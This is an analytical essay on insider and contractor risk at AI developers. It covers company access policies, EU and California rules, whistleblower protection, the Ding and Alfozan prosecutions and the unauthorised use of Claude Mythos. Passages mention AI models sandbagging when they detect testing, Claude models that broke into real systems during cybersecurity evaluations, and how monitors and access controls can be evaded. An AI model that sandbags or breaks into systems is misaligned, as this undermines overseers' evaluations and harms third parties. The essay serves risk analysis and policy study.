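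OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined the Critical level. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it expected to update it before any of its models reached that level, according to a passage quoted by METR. On 18 August, the update was still only planned. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the detailed rules for its most dangerous model after finding that it might need them.

### Anthropic's restrictions by asset

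Anthropic has published more about who can access particular assets. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists controls that the company planned in October 2024, some of which were already in place. Under these controls, staff would have different clearance levels, and their roles would determine whether they could see sensitive material such as training techniques.

Under Anthropic's plan, nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access to model weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware security device and get another employee's approval. Access would be temporary and as narrow as possible. Anthropic also planned tools that would let researchers work on a model without direct access to its weights. Such tools make the restriction less disruptive, because most researchers need to run or modify a model but do not need a copy of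 its weights. Amazon and Cohere describe similar controls in the policies that METR compared.

Anthropic planned these controls for a security standard called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), now superseded, required the company to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal weights, including its own employees. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then narrowed it to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", as well as insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced.

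Anthropic argued that the biological threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It said that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. It is weaker if the thief publishes them, since a single employee could then give everyone an unguarded model.

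Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. In the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

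One of those recommendations is that once AI can replace a developer's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, even malicious insiders with the highest access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require limits on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation addresses a weakness in Conjecture's rule, under which the chief executive held every secret.

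The July version also reduced what many employees can read. Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models. It removes sensitive details from the public copy. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the complete report. Now Anthropic promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal deletions. Anthropic explained that some information was important for judging risk but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

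By Conjecture's arithmetic, 200 people who are each 99% reliable have only a 13% chance of all keeping a secret. But the group has to be large enough for someone to notice a mistake and object. The policy sets no criteria for choosing the 200, so it does not guarantee that they include the people most likely to disagree with management.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | Who keeps access | Contractors |
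|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | A project that might speed up AI | Project leader and coordinator | People on a written list | Covers outside collaborators |
| OpenAI's tents, reported in 2025 | An important project | Unclear | Staff read in to the project | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Astra pause, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber ability | OpenAI, by security requirement | Anyone whose work meets the requirements | No separate rule |
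| Meta, as quoted in 2025 | High or critical risk | Meta; no named official | Core research team or a few experts | Not named |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A specified dangerous ability | Google; no named official | Depends on the security measures chosen | Not named |
| Anthropic's weight controls, planned in 2024 | A request for weights | Another employee approves | People with a stated reason, temporarily | Not named |
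| Anthropic's Risk Reports, July 2026 | Sensitive details in a report | Anthropic | At least 200 employees | Not among the guaranteed readers |

These rules restrict access by subject, role or activity, and none requires evidence that someone intends harm. A person who approves requests can still refuse one that looks suspicious.

Companies gather evidence about individuals mainly through monitoring. Anthropic planned to monitor access to weights and other valuable material, encourage staff to report insider risks, and plant fake weight files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Its current policy sets a more ambitious goal, called "eyes on everything", of logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* mentions "insider-risk programs" but does not describe them in comparable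 detail.

Role limits make this monitoring easier. If only 50 people need a set of files, a request from anyone else is unusual enough to investigate, but it would not stand out if all staff browsed freely. Monitoring can still miss what an authorised person does after reading a file, particularly if they remember the contents instead of copying them.

OpenAI's new monitors for Astra look at the model's actions and reasoning. They should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. They might catch an employee who tells the model to steal data, but not one who photographs a screen.

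Outsiders have verified very little of this. METR compared the companies' written promises but did not inspect their access records. The account of OpenAI's tents comes from unnamed sources, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) bases its report of the August pause on what the company told Axios. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures kept anyone safe.

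### What the EU code asks about insiders

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is more specific about insiders than most company policies. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused. The security commitment, which METR quotes, requires signatories to protect their most capable models against unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft throughout their lifetime.

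An appendix to the code applies this to unreleased weights. Signatories should authorise only people who need access and review those permissions at least every six months. They should run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to the weights, and on those with access to the systems that control it. They should also train staff to recognise insider threats. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

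The code combines a role-based rule with a check on each individual, and it explicitly includes contractors. But these measures mainly protect model weights, so a company could follow them closely and still let all its staff read the results of a biological-weapons evaluation.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, is less demanding about access. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", but does not specify who may see them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's published framework under the California law and its public summary for the EU code.

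### The cost to safety work

Need-to-know rules depend on someone being able to tell in advance who needs a piece of information. This is difficult in safety work because a danger may become clear only when people combine findings from different teams. Suppose one team finds that a model gives poor advice on growing a pathogen, and another finds that the same model sometimes underperforms when it detects that it is being tested. Either result might seem reassuring or minor by itself, but someone who knew both would suspect that the first team had underestimated the model.

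Buck and Anders think insiders' most important advantage is knowing how companies train models to behave safely, what goes wrong in that training and how they fix it. Outside researchers rarely see these details. Some company employees told Buck that inside information had moderately changed their view of the danger, while others said it had made little difference.

Their examples suggest that secrecy can also mislead the company that practises it. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, and Buck heard that it was guarding the underlying training method in the mistaken belief that its competitors already knew it. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had also worked out how to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published the result. Knowing this sooner would have helped outsiders forecast AI progress.

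Buck and Anders expect the problem to worsen if AI begins to speed up AI research. A company with a secure lead would have less reason to release its models, so outsiders could fall further behind just as each month mattered more. They warn that the public might learn of an important safety decision only after it was irreversible. Internal compartments could leave employees outside the leading project with little more information than the public.

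Secrecy can also protect managers from criticism. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many AI risks were not yet regulated.

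The harm from restricting staff access depends on what the company restricts. A safety researcher seldom needs a copy of the weights to notice that a model is dangerous, so strict limits on access to the weights do little harm. Strict limits on access to evaluation results do much more harm, because those results are often the evidence of danger.

### Protection for people who speak up

Anthropic allows staff to report suspected breaches of its safety policy anonymously. They can go to the official responsible for the policy or to at least one executive who does not report to that official. If the complaint is about the official, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The company promises to investigate, update the board every quarter and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It also promises that non-disparagement agreements will not prevent employees, former employees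 or job candidates from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, it published a revised procedure that also lets employees ask informal questions before deciding whether to report.

Anthropic's policy says it must give its full Risk Report to one or more outside reviewers if the report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out details readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers' copy can omit only what must be deleted for legal reasons. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can ask for a review. These are company promises, and Anthropic can amend the policy with its board's approval after consulting the trust.

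SB 53 gives some employees a legal right to report certain dangers. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop them, or punish them for reporting. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's AI provisions or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who reported a monthly update.

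Under the definition METR quotes, a catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also involve one of the listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Employees do not have to wait for harm to happen, but they need evidence that connects the company's activities to a danger on that scale.

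The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity evaluator or a member of the security team would normally qualify. An engineer who maintains the office network and comes across a worrying test result might not. The law does not protect contractors or visiting researchers, because they are not employees of the developer, or anyone who goes to the press.

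California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law and report it to the government or a manager. It is less useful if the company's conduct is dangerous but legal. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Buck and Anders describe these as quarterly reports and count them among the weaker forms of transparency. Officials could learn from these reports about a danger that most employees cannot see, provided the company has recognised it.

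European law protects more kinds of worker than California's SB 53. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the directive covers contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. A contractor who tests a model for a developer in Paris could therefore have protection that a contractor doing the same work in San Francisco would lack under SB 53, though neither could report a test result that the developer had kept from them.

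## Insider cases at Google and OpenAI

Google already limited its most sensitive files to staff whose jobs involved them when Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, began copying its designs for AI supercomputers in 2022. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. OpenAI reserved a conference room for its executives, and US prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who was not allowed in it, hid a recorder there in 2026. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and no jury has heard his case, so the account of his conduct below relies on prosecutors' allegations.

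### What Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on software for its data centres, where thousands of chips work together to train AI models. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

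The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chip (the TPU), its systems built from graphics processors (GPUs), a custom network card, and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They did not include a model that a thief could run, and were most valuable to someone who wanted to build a large data centre. Ding told investors that he could build one by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

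The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google also restricted some floors by badge, logged file transfers and compared where an employee badged in with where their account logged on. It automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China, North Korea or Iran, and its employment contract prohibited outside work that conflicted with its business.

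The indictment gives enough dates to compare what Ding did with what Google knew at the time.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Began uploading files | It had logs of the uploads but did not notice them |
| June 2022 | Received emails about a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up | He did not report the offer |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | He did not report his role |
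| May 2023 | Stopped the first series of uploads and was running his own Chinese company, Zhisuan | He did not report the company |
| 24 November 2023 | Presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | It found out five weeks later |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files while in China | It detected this and questioned him by 8 December |
| 14 December 2023 | Booked a one-way ticket to Beijing | It did not know |
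| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | It received his resignation by email |
| 29 December 2023 | Still had a week left in his job | It learned of the Beijing presentation, cut off his access and found the earlier uploads |

Google missed its best chance to stop Ding on 8 December, when he told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google's logs already held a record of a year of earlier uploads, but the company did not find it for another three weeks. The Justice Department says Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement.

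He had also asked a colleague to scan his badge at the office while he was in China. Google discovered this from camera footage at the end of December.

### The overturned espionage verdict

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria decided that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out the seven economic espionage counts on 20 August, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

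The problem with the evidence was that it dated from months after Ding had finished the uploads at issue. He applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, and a Zhisuan memo from that December listed government agencies as possible customers. Chhabria said at a hearing that he found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

Ding's theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* noted that he is appealing. The sanctions named five Chinese entities, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over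 trade secret theft* (2026).

Prosecutors could not prove that Ding meant to help the Chinese state when he took the files, even with his emails and presentations in evidence. An employer applying a misuse test does not have to prove that intent, because a secret job with a competitor and a thousand copied files would be reason enough to withdraw access, whichever country or company stood to gain.

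### Which rule would have stopped Ding

A background check would probably have found nothing, because Google hired Ding three years before his first upload and the emails about the Rongshu job began about three weeks after that upload. Monitoring was more likely to catch him, because he kept uploading for almost a year. If Google had noticed the pattern in the first month, it would have lost some files but kept most of them.

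Google's need-to-know limit did not stop him because Google had authorised him to see confidential material on its data centres generally, including the hardware. His job was to make GPUs run efficiently, but the stolen files included the internal specifications of the TPU, a different chip. If his work on GPUs did not require those specifications, a narrower limit would have kept them from him. It could not have protected the GPU software, because writing it was his job.

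Ding is a Chinese citizen, so a bar on Chinese citizens would have stopped him. He became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A bar that used the export rules' definition of a foreign person, which excludes permanent residents, would therefore no longer have covered him when he began uploading files.

### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025. He is a Saudi citizen who studied at MIT and Berkeley and had spent five years at Meta, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives met and briefed government officials. The recorder was a circuit board with a microphone, a model that sells for $24 on Amazon.

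OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket with his wife and baby. His lawyers say he had booked the trip in advance and was about to start parental leave.

Investigators found no files on the recorder's memory card but later reported finding hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Prosecutors say that he sorted the files by date, used AI to transcribe some of them and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele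 companiei*, citing the Financial Times, puts the total at more than 160 hours and reports that one recording captured a meeting with a foreign government.

If that is correct, the recording began weeks before 28 September, the date investigators first gave for the device's installation. OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

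Alfozan faces a single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* reported that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, but say their investigation is continuing. His lawyers deny that he has any covert ties to the Saudi state and describe him as an over-curious hobbyist.

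Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, which would have left Alfozan with little to lose by fleeing (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026). Earlier in November, Chhabria, who had also overturned Ding's espionage convictions, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence for a more serious charge.

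### What OpenAI could have known

Some of the possible warning signs were in OpenAI's systems. Prosecutors say Alfozan used an internal tool to ask where the company's leaders met. He also asked repeatedly about OpenAI's dealings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, including a ministry visit on 9 September. Some of these queries may have come after the recording began.

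Other facts were public. A venture capital firm in Riyadh listed him as a partner, and he had said on an Arabic podcast that he hoped to return to Saudi Arabia eventually. OpenAI was less likely to know about his private messages. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him over WhatsApp for an AI project, and that in May 2026 he agreed with a message saying that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026)).

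None of these facts would have given a security officer reason to look behind a television. Many immigrants have business contacts in their home countries and think about going back. Agents also found electronic devices at Alfozan's house, which his lawyers say monitor heating, water use and the cat's litter box. The queries about executive meeting rooms were more unusual for a product engineer and could have justified a conversation with him if anyone had been reviewing them.

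OpenAI already had a need-to-know limit on the room, since only executives and their assistants could book it, but this did not physically keep others out. Limits on files would not have helped either, because a microphone records speech whatever files its owner can open. A spoken summary of an evaluation could reveal a finding that the company has restricted on its servers. The useful protections here were physical, such as a lock, a camera inside the room and frequent searches for devices. A routine check found the recorder, but prosecutors say it had captured weeks of meetings by then.

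Whether a nationality bar would have worked depends on whom it covered and what it restricted. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, so the definition in the export rules would not have covered him. A bar on all non-citizens would have, though his lawyers say he was about to become a US citizen. To work, that bar would also have had to keep him out of the building. The order that Anthropic received in June 2026 restricted access to models, and a similar order would still have let him walk past the conference room.

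According to Antena 3, he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so a bar on Saudi citizens would have excluded only one engineer. But nobody could have known in advance to single out Saudi Arabia, and a bar broad enough to include it without that knowledge would have excluded many other people.

### Pressure from foreign governments

The best argument for considering nationality is that some governments can compel their citizens to help them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A researcher with parents in China may also fear what could happen to them if she refuses. On this view, even a loyal employee is a risk, and an interview about her intentions would not reveal it because she does not yet intend to pass on information.

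Foreign intelligence services try to steal company secrets. A US jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. His conviction shows that a state directed such attempts, but it doesn't show that the state could make any Chinese engineer take part.

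Citizenship is also a poor measure of exposure to pressure. A naturalised American may have parents in the same Chinese city as a colleague who still holds a Chinese passport. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE Power, was born in China but was a US citizen when he took the company's turbine secrets. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage (Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024)). A citizenship rule would not have flagged him, and the country-of-birth test that the Deemed Export Advisory Committee proposed in 2007 would have done so only by flagging every Chinese-born American.

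Governments can also recruit people who have no citizenship tie to them. Saudi Arabia obtained information about its critics from two Twitter employees a decade ago, according to US prosecutors. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi citizen, but the other, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before he could stand trial, and a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent. He appealed in *United States v. Abouammo*.

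In the Ding and Alfozan cases, the public evidence suggests ambition more than coercion. Rongshu offered Ding a salary of about $14,800 a month plus stock, and the alleged messages to Alfozan were about a job. Such offers may appeal more to someone who already hopes to return home, which links nationality to risk, but they do not work only on foreigners. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before he became an executive at Uber, an American rival. According to the Justice Department, the judge who sentenced him to 18 months called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen.

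### Counting spies by origin

In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who had spied on governments or companies in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were born abroad. In an average year, the authorities identified about one spy for every 2.2 million foreign-born residents and one for every 13.1 million people born in the United States, so the rate of identified spies was about six times as high among immigrants.

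In the invented company described earlier, where 1,200 of 3,000 staff are foreign, a ratio of six would mean that foreign staff accounted for 80% of leakers. This makes a bar look more useful than it did when the assumed ratio was three, but there are several reasons to doubt that the ratio applies to an AI company.

Nowrasteh compared spies with the whole population, including children and people whose jobs gave them nothing to steal. Immigrants make up a larger share of engineers than of the general population, so they more often have access to secrets. A fair comparison for an AI developer would be between immigrant and US-born engineers with the same access, and the gap might be smaller. He also counted by country of birth, so his foreign-born group includes naturalised citizens, whom a bar on non-citizens would not affect.

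A count of this kind also includes only people whom investigators caught, so the observed ratio is wrong if they detect one group more often than the other. If they were three times as likely to catch a foreign-born spy, a true ratio of two would appear as six. The count could also understate the ratio, because a spy backed by a professional intelligence service may be harder to catch than an American who takes files to a new job. Nobody knows how many cases remain undiscovered in either group.

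Evidence suggests that prosecutors did treat the groups differently. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), by the lawyer Andrew Kim, examined a sample of cases under the Economic Espionage Act. People with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants from 1997 to 2008 and 52% from 2009 to 2015. About 21% of the defendants with Chinese names were never proven guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names. Weaker initial evidence is a more likely explanation for this gap than more Chinese spying, though more spying could explain the rise in charges. Kim inferred ethnicity from names, which is imprecise and mixes American citizens with foreign nationals.

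Charging decisions also distort the record. An engineer who takes a method to a rival in California may face a civil lawsuit or nothing, while one who takes the same method to a rival in Shanghai may face an FBI investigation and federal charges. A dataset of federal prosecutions would then include only the second engineer.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative was the largest test of a search focused on one country. The department began it in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit, and the Biden administration ended it in February 2022. The department never published a full list of cases, so reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled one in December 2021. They found 77 cases against 148 people, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted by then.

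Some cases were still pending and some defendants were abroad, so the low figure does not mean that the other three quarters were innocent. The charges are more revealing, as only 19 of the 77 cases included one under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both economic espionage and ordinary trade secret theft. Many of the others accused academics of hiding Chinese affiliations or funding on forms.

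The prosecution of Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, was one of these. Prosecutors said he had concealed his post at a Chinese university from NASA, which funded his research. After a mistrial in June 2021, a judge acquitted him, finding that NASA had received the research it paid for and that prosecutors could not prove Hu knew the funding restriction applied to Chinese universities, according to Arnold & Porter (2021). The Wire China describes the prosecutions of academics under the Initiative as "mostly failed", but it counts Ding's case as the kind of brazen theft the department wanted to pursue.

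The investigations also affected scientists whom nobody accused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research. The study also used publication records to show that more scientists of Chinese descent left the United States after the Initiative began. Researchers who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer the survey, and the pandemic and better funding in China probably contributed to the departures. Even so, the policy may have led some scientists to take their knowledge to China, which it was meant to prevent.

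The Initiative's record is weak evidence about whether Chinese scientists steal more often than others, because investigators were looking for links to China. It is better evidence about the harm of using nationality to decide whom to investigate. The Initiative was legally a misuse test, since prosecutors had to prove what each defendant had done, but in practice it put one group under suspicion before there was evidence against most of its members.

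### Counterintelligence hiring

AI developers have started to hire counterintelligence staff, who look for evidence about individuals. At the salaries Revelio Labs recorded, ten investigators would cost $2 million to $5 million a year, far less than a developer would lose by barring hundreds of researchers.

Ding presented his company at an investor conference in Beijing, and Rongshu's chief executive told investors that Ding was its chief technology officer. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree". An investigator who checked foreign business sources for the names of staff with access to sensitive files might have found him before Google did. After the December upload, the investigator could also have searched Ding's earlier transfers immediately instead of accepting a signed promise.

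Such a team could easily reproduce the bias of the China Initiative. If it searches only Chinese and Saudi business records, it will find only Chinese and Saudi employees with undeclared jobs, and the results will seem to confirm that it searched in the right place. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing whom to check by what they can access, and by running the same searches on everyone in that group. It would then check an American engineer secretly advising a competitor in Texas as thoroughly as it would check Ding.

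## Contractors and the reported unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

Ding and Alfozan worked directly for Google and OpenAI, but the person at the centre of the Claude Mythos case reportedly had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work for another company. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would share Claude Mythos Preview with about 40 organisations to give them a head start in fixing their software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

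### What Anthropic confirmed and what one source claimed

Bloomberg relied mainly on one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, this person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that Bloomberg did not name. The group shared a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. They guessed where Mythos was running based on the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models, which they knew from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that does AI training work for several leading developers.

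Two weaknesses at suppliers therefore seem to have combined, with the Mercor breach helping the group find the model and the contract worker's permission helping them use it. Bloomberg did not say that Mercor was the unnamed company. According to Tom's Hardware, the attackers who breached Mercor got in through another firm's software tool and took about four terabytes of data. If so, a fault at a supplier's own supplier helped expose the model.

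The source said that the group had not asked Mythos about cybersecurity and had built simple websites instead, partly in the hope that Anthropic would not notice. The source also said that members could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Because the source took part in the unauthorised use, they had an obvious reason to describe it as harmless. A live demonstration is good evidence that someone could use the model, but it does not establish what the group had done with it before. Anthropic's logs might show this, but the company has not published them.

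Anthropic confirmed much less. It told AFP that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's computer environment, according to Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). AFP added that a small number of vendors help Anthropic develop its models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond the vendor's environment.

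It is unclear how the access ended. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group could still use the model. When VKTR described the investigation later that month, Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off. There appears to be no later public account.

### Why contractors are hard to check

A misuse test depends on someone noticing evidence about a person and telling whoever controls access. A developer can interview its own employees and ask their managers about changes in behaviour. If the person is a contractor, the supplier holds most of that information, and the developer may see only an account name. In the Mythos case, the supplier might have learned that its worker belonged to a channel about unreleased models, but it had little reason to look, and membership alone would not have proved that the worker meant to break any rule.

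Monitoring requests to the model would not necessarily have helped either, because evaluators try all kinds of tasks and a request to build a simple website would look ordinary. Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, quoted in techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, argued that Anthropic could log and track use of the model and should have been able to stop unauthorised access, especially during such a limited release. His criticism is strongest as a point about checking who is using the model. A filter for attack code would have found nothing suspicious in the group's requests as the source described them, but checking each account against a list of people approved for Mythos could have blocked the first request.

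Such a check applies a need-to-know rule to each model. If Bloomberg's source is right, the worker had a genuine reason to use some Anthropic models, but either the worker's account or the vendor's environment also gave access to one the worker had no permission to use. Better background checks would probably not have fixed that.

A separate set of incidents shows how late a developer can learn about events at a supplier. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models had reached the internet through a misconfigured environment at Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says the company began the review after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. The earliest incident dated from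 April, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. The harm came from models rather than a dishonest worker, but Anthropic had the transcripts and still took about three months to discover the earliest incident.

Category tests pose a different problem with contractors because the developer has to rely on the supplier to enforce them. The developer cannot discipline the supplier's employees itself, so it has to write the rule into the supplier's contract. The supplier also usually decides who does the work, so it effectively decides who "needs" the material. For a nationality rule, the developer also has to obtain each worker's citizenship and immigration status from the supplier. None of the reports gives the Mythos worker's nationality, so nobody outside the case can say whether such a rule would have covered that person.

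### From the contract to the login

Suppose a developer hires an evaluation firm, which gets its workers from a staffing agency, which hires a freelancer. The developer's contract binds the evaluation firm, but the freelancer has promised the developer nothing unless she signs a separate agreement with it. Lawyers can reduce this gap with "flow-down" clauses, which require each company to put the same terms into its own contracts. If one company leaves them out, the developer can still sue the evaluation firm, but any claim against the freelancer would have to rely on general laws about trade secrets or computer misuse.

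Each company in this chain may assume that another has vetted the freelancer. The agency might have checked only her identity and qualifications, because it did not know she would use an unreleased model. The developer can avoid this by specifying which checks are required, asking for her name before it creates an account, and requiring its approval for any new subcontractor. The developer also needs the firm to report problems quickly. A firm that expects to lose the contract over one suspicious worker has a reason to handle the matter without telling the developer, so the developer would do better to penalise late reports rather than early ones.

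Shared logins can defeat all of this, because the developer vets one person but several people use the account. Jeff Brown, a security adviser quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), blamed the Mythos access on a contractor, predictable web addresses and "shared credentials". This was his opinion, not a finding by investigators. Bloomberg's source said that the group relied on the worker's access, which could mean that the worker gave them a password or operated the account for them. A physical security key would make sharing a password much harder. It would not stop the worker from operating the account for others, although the developer might notice activity at unusual hours or for far longer than the assigned task required.

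Access should also end when the work does. In the Mythos case, The Next Web described the worker as "currently employed" at the contractor, but the wording of Bloomberg's report leaves open whether the contract work had finished. If it had, somebody should already have closed the account. A developer that relies on the supplier to report departures will sometimes close accounts too late. It can instead set every contractor's account to expire on a fixed date, so that a forgotten email causes a current contractor to lose access too early rather than letting a former one keep it.

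### Published requirements for suppliers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers several of these duties in its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Under control PS-7, an organisation must set security requirements for outside workers, make their employers follow them and monitor whether they do. Suppliers must also notify the organisation when a worker with a login or badge moves to another job or leaves. The organisation chooses the deadline for this notice, so it could allow 30 days and still comply with the control, even if a former contractor kept access for a month.

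AI companies' commitments focus on protecting model weights and containing the model. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy, since replaced, required the company to document how its models would meet the same security criteria in a partner's environment as in its own. Those criteria addressed the theft of weights, and no report suggests that the Mythos group obtained any.

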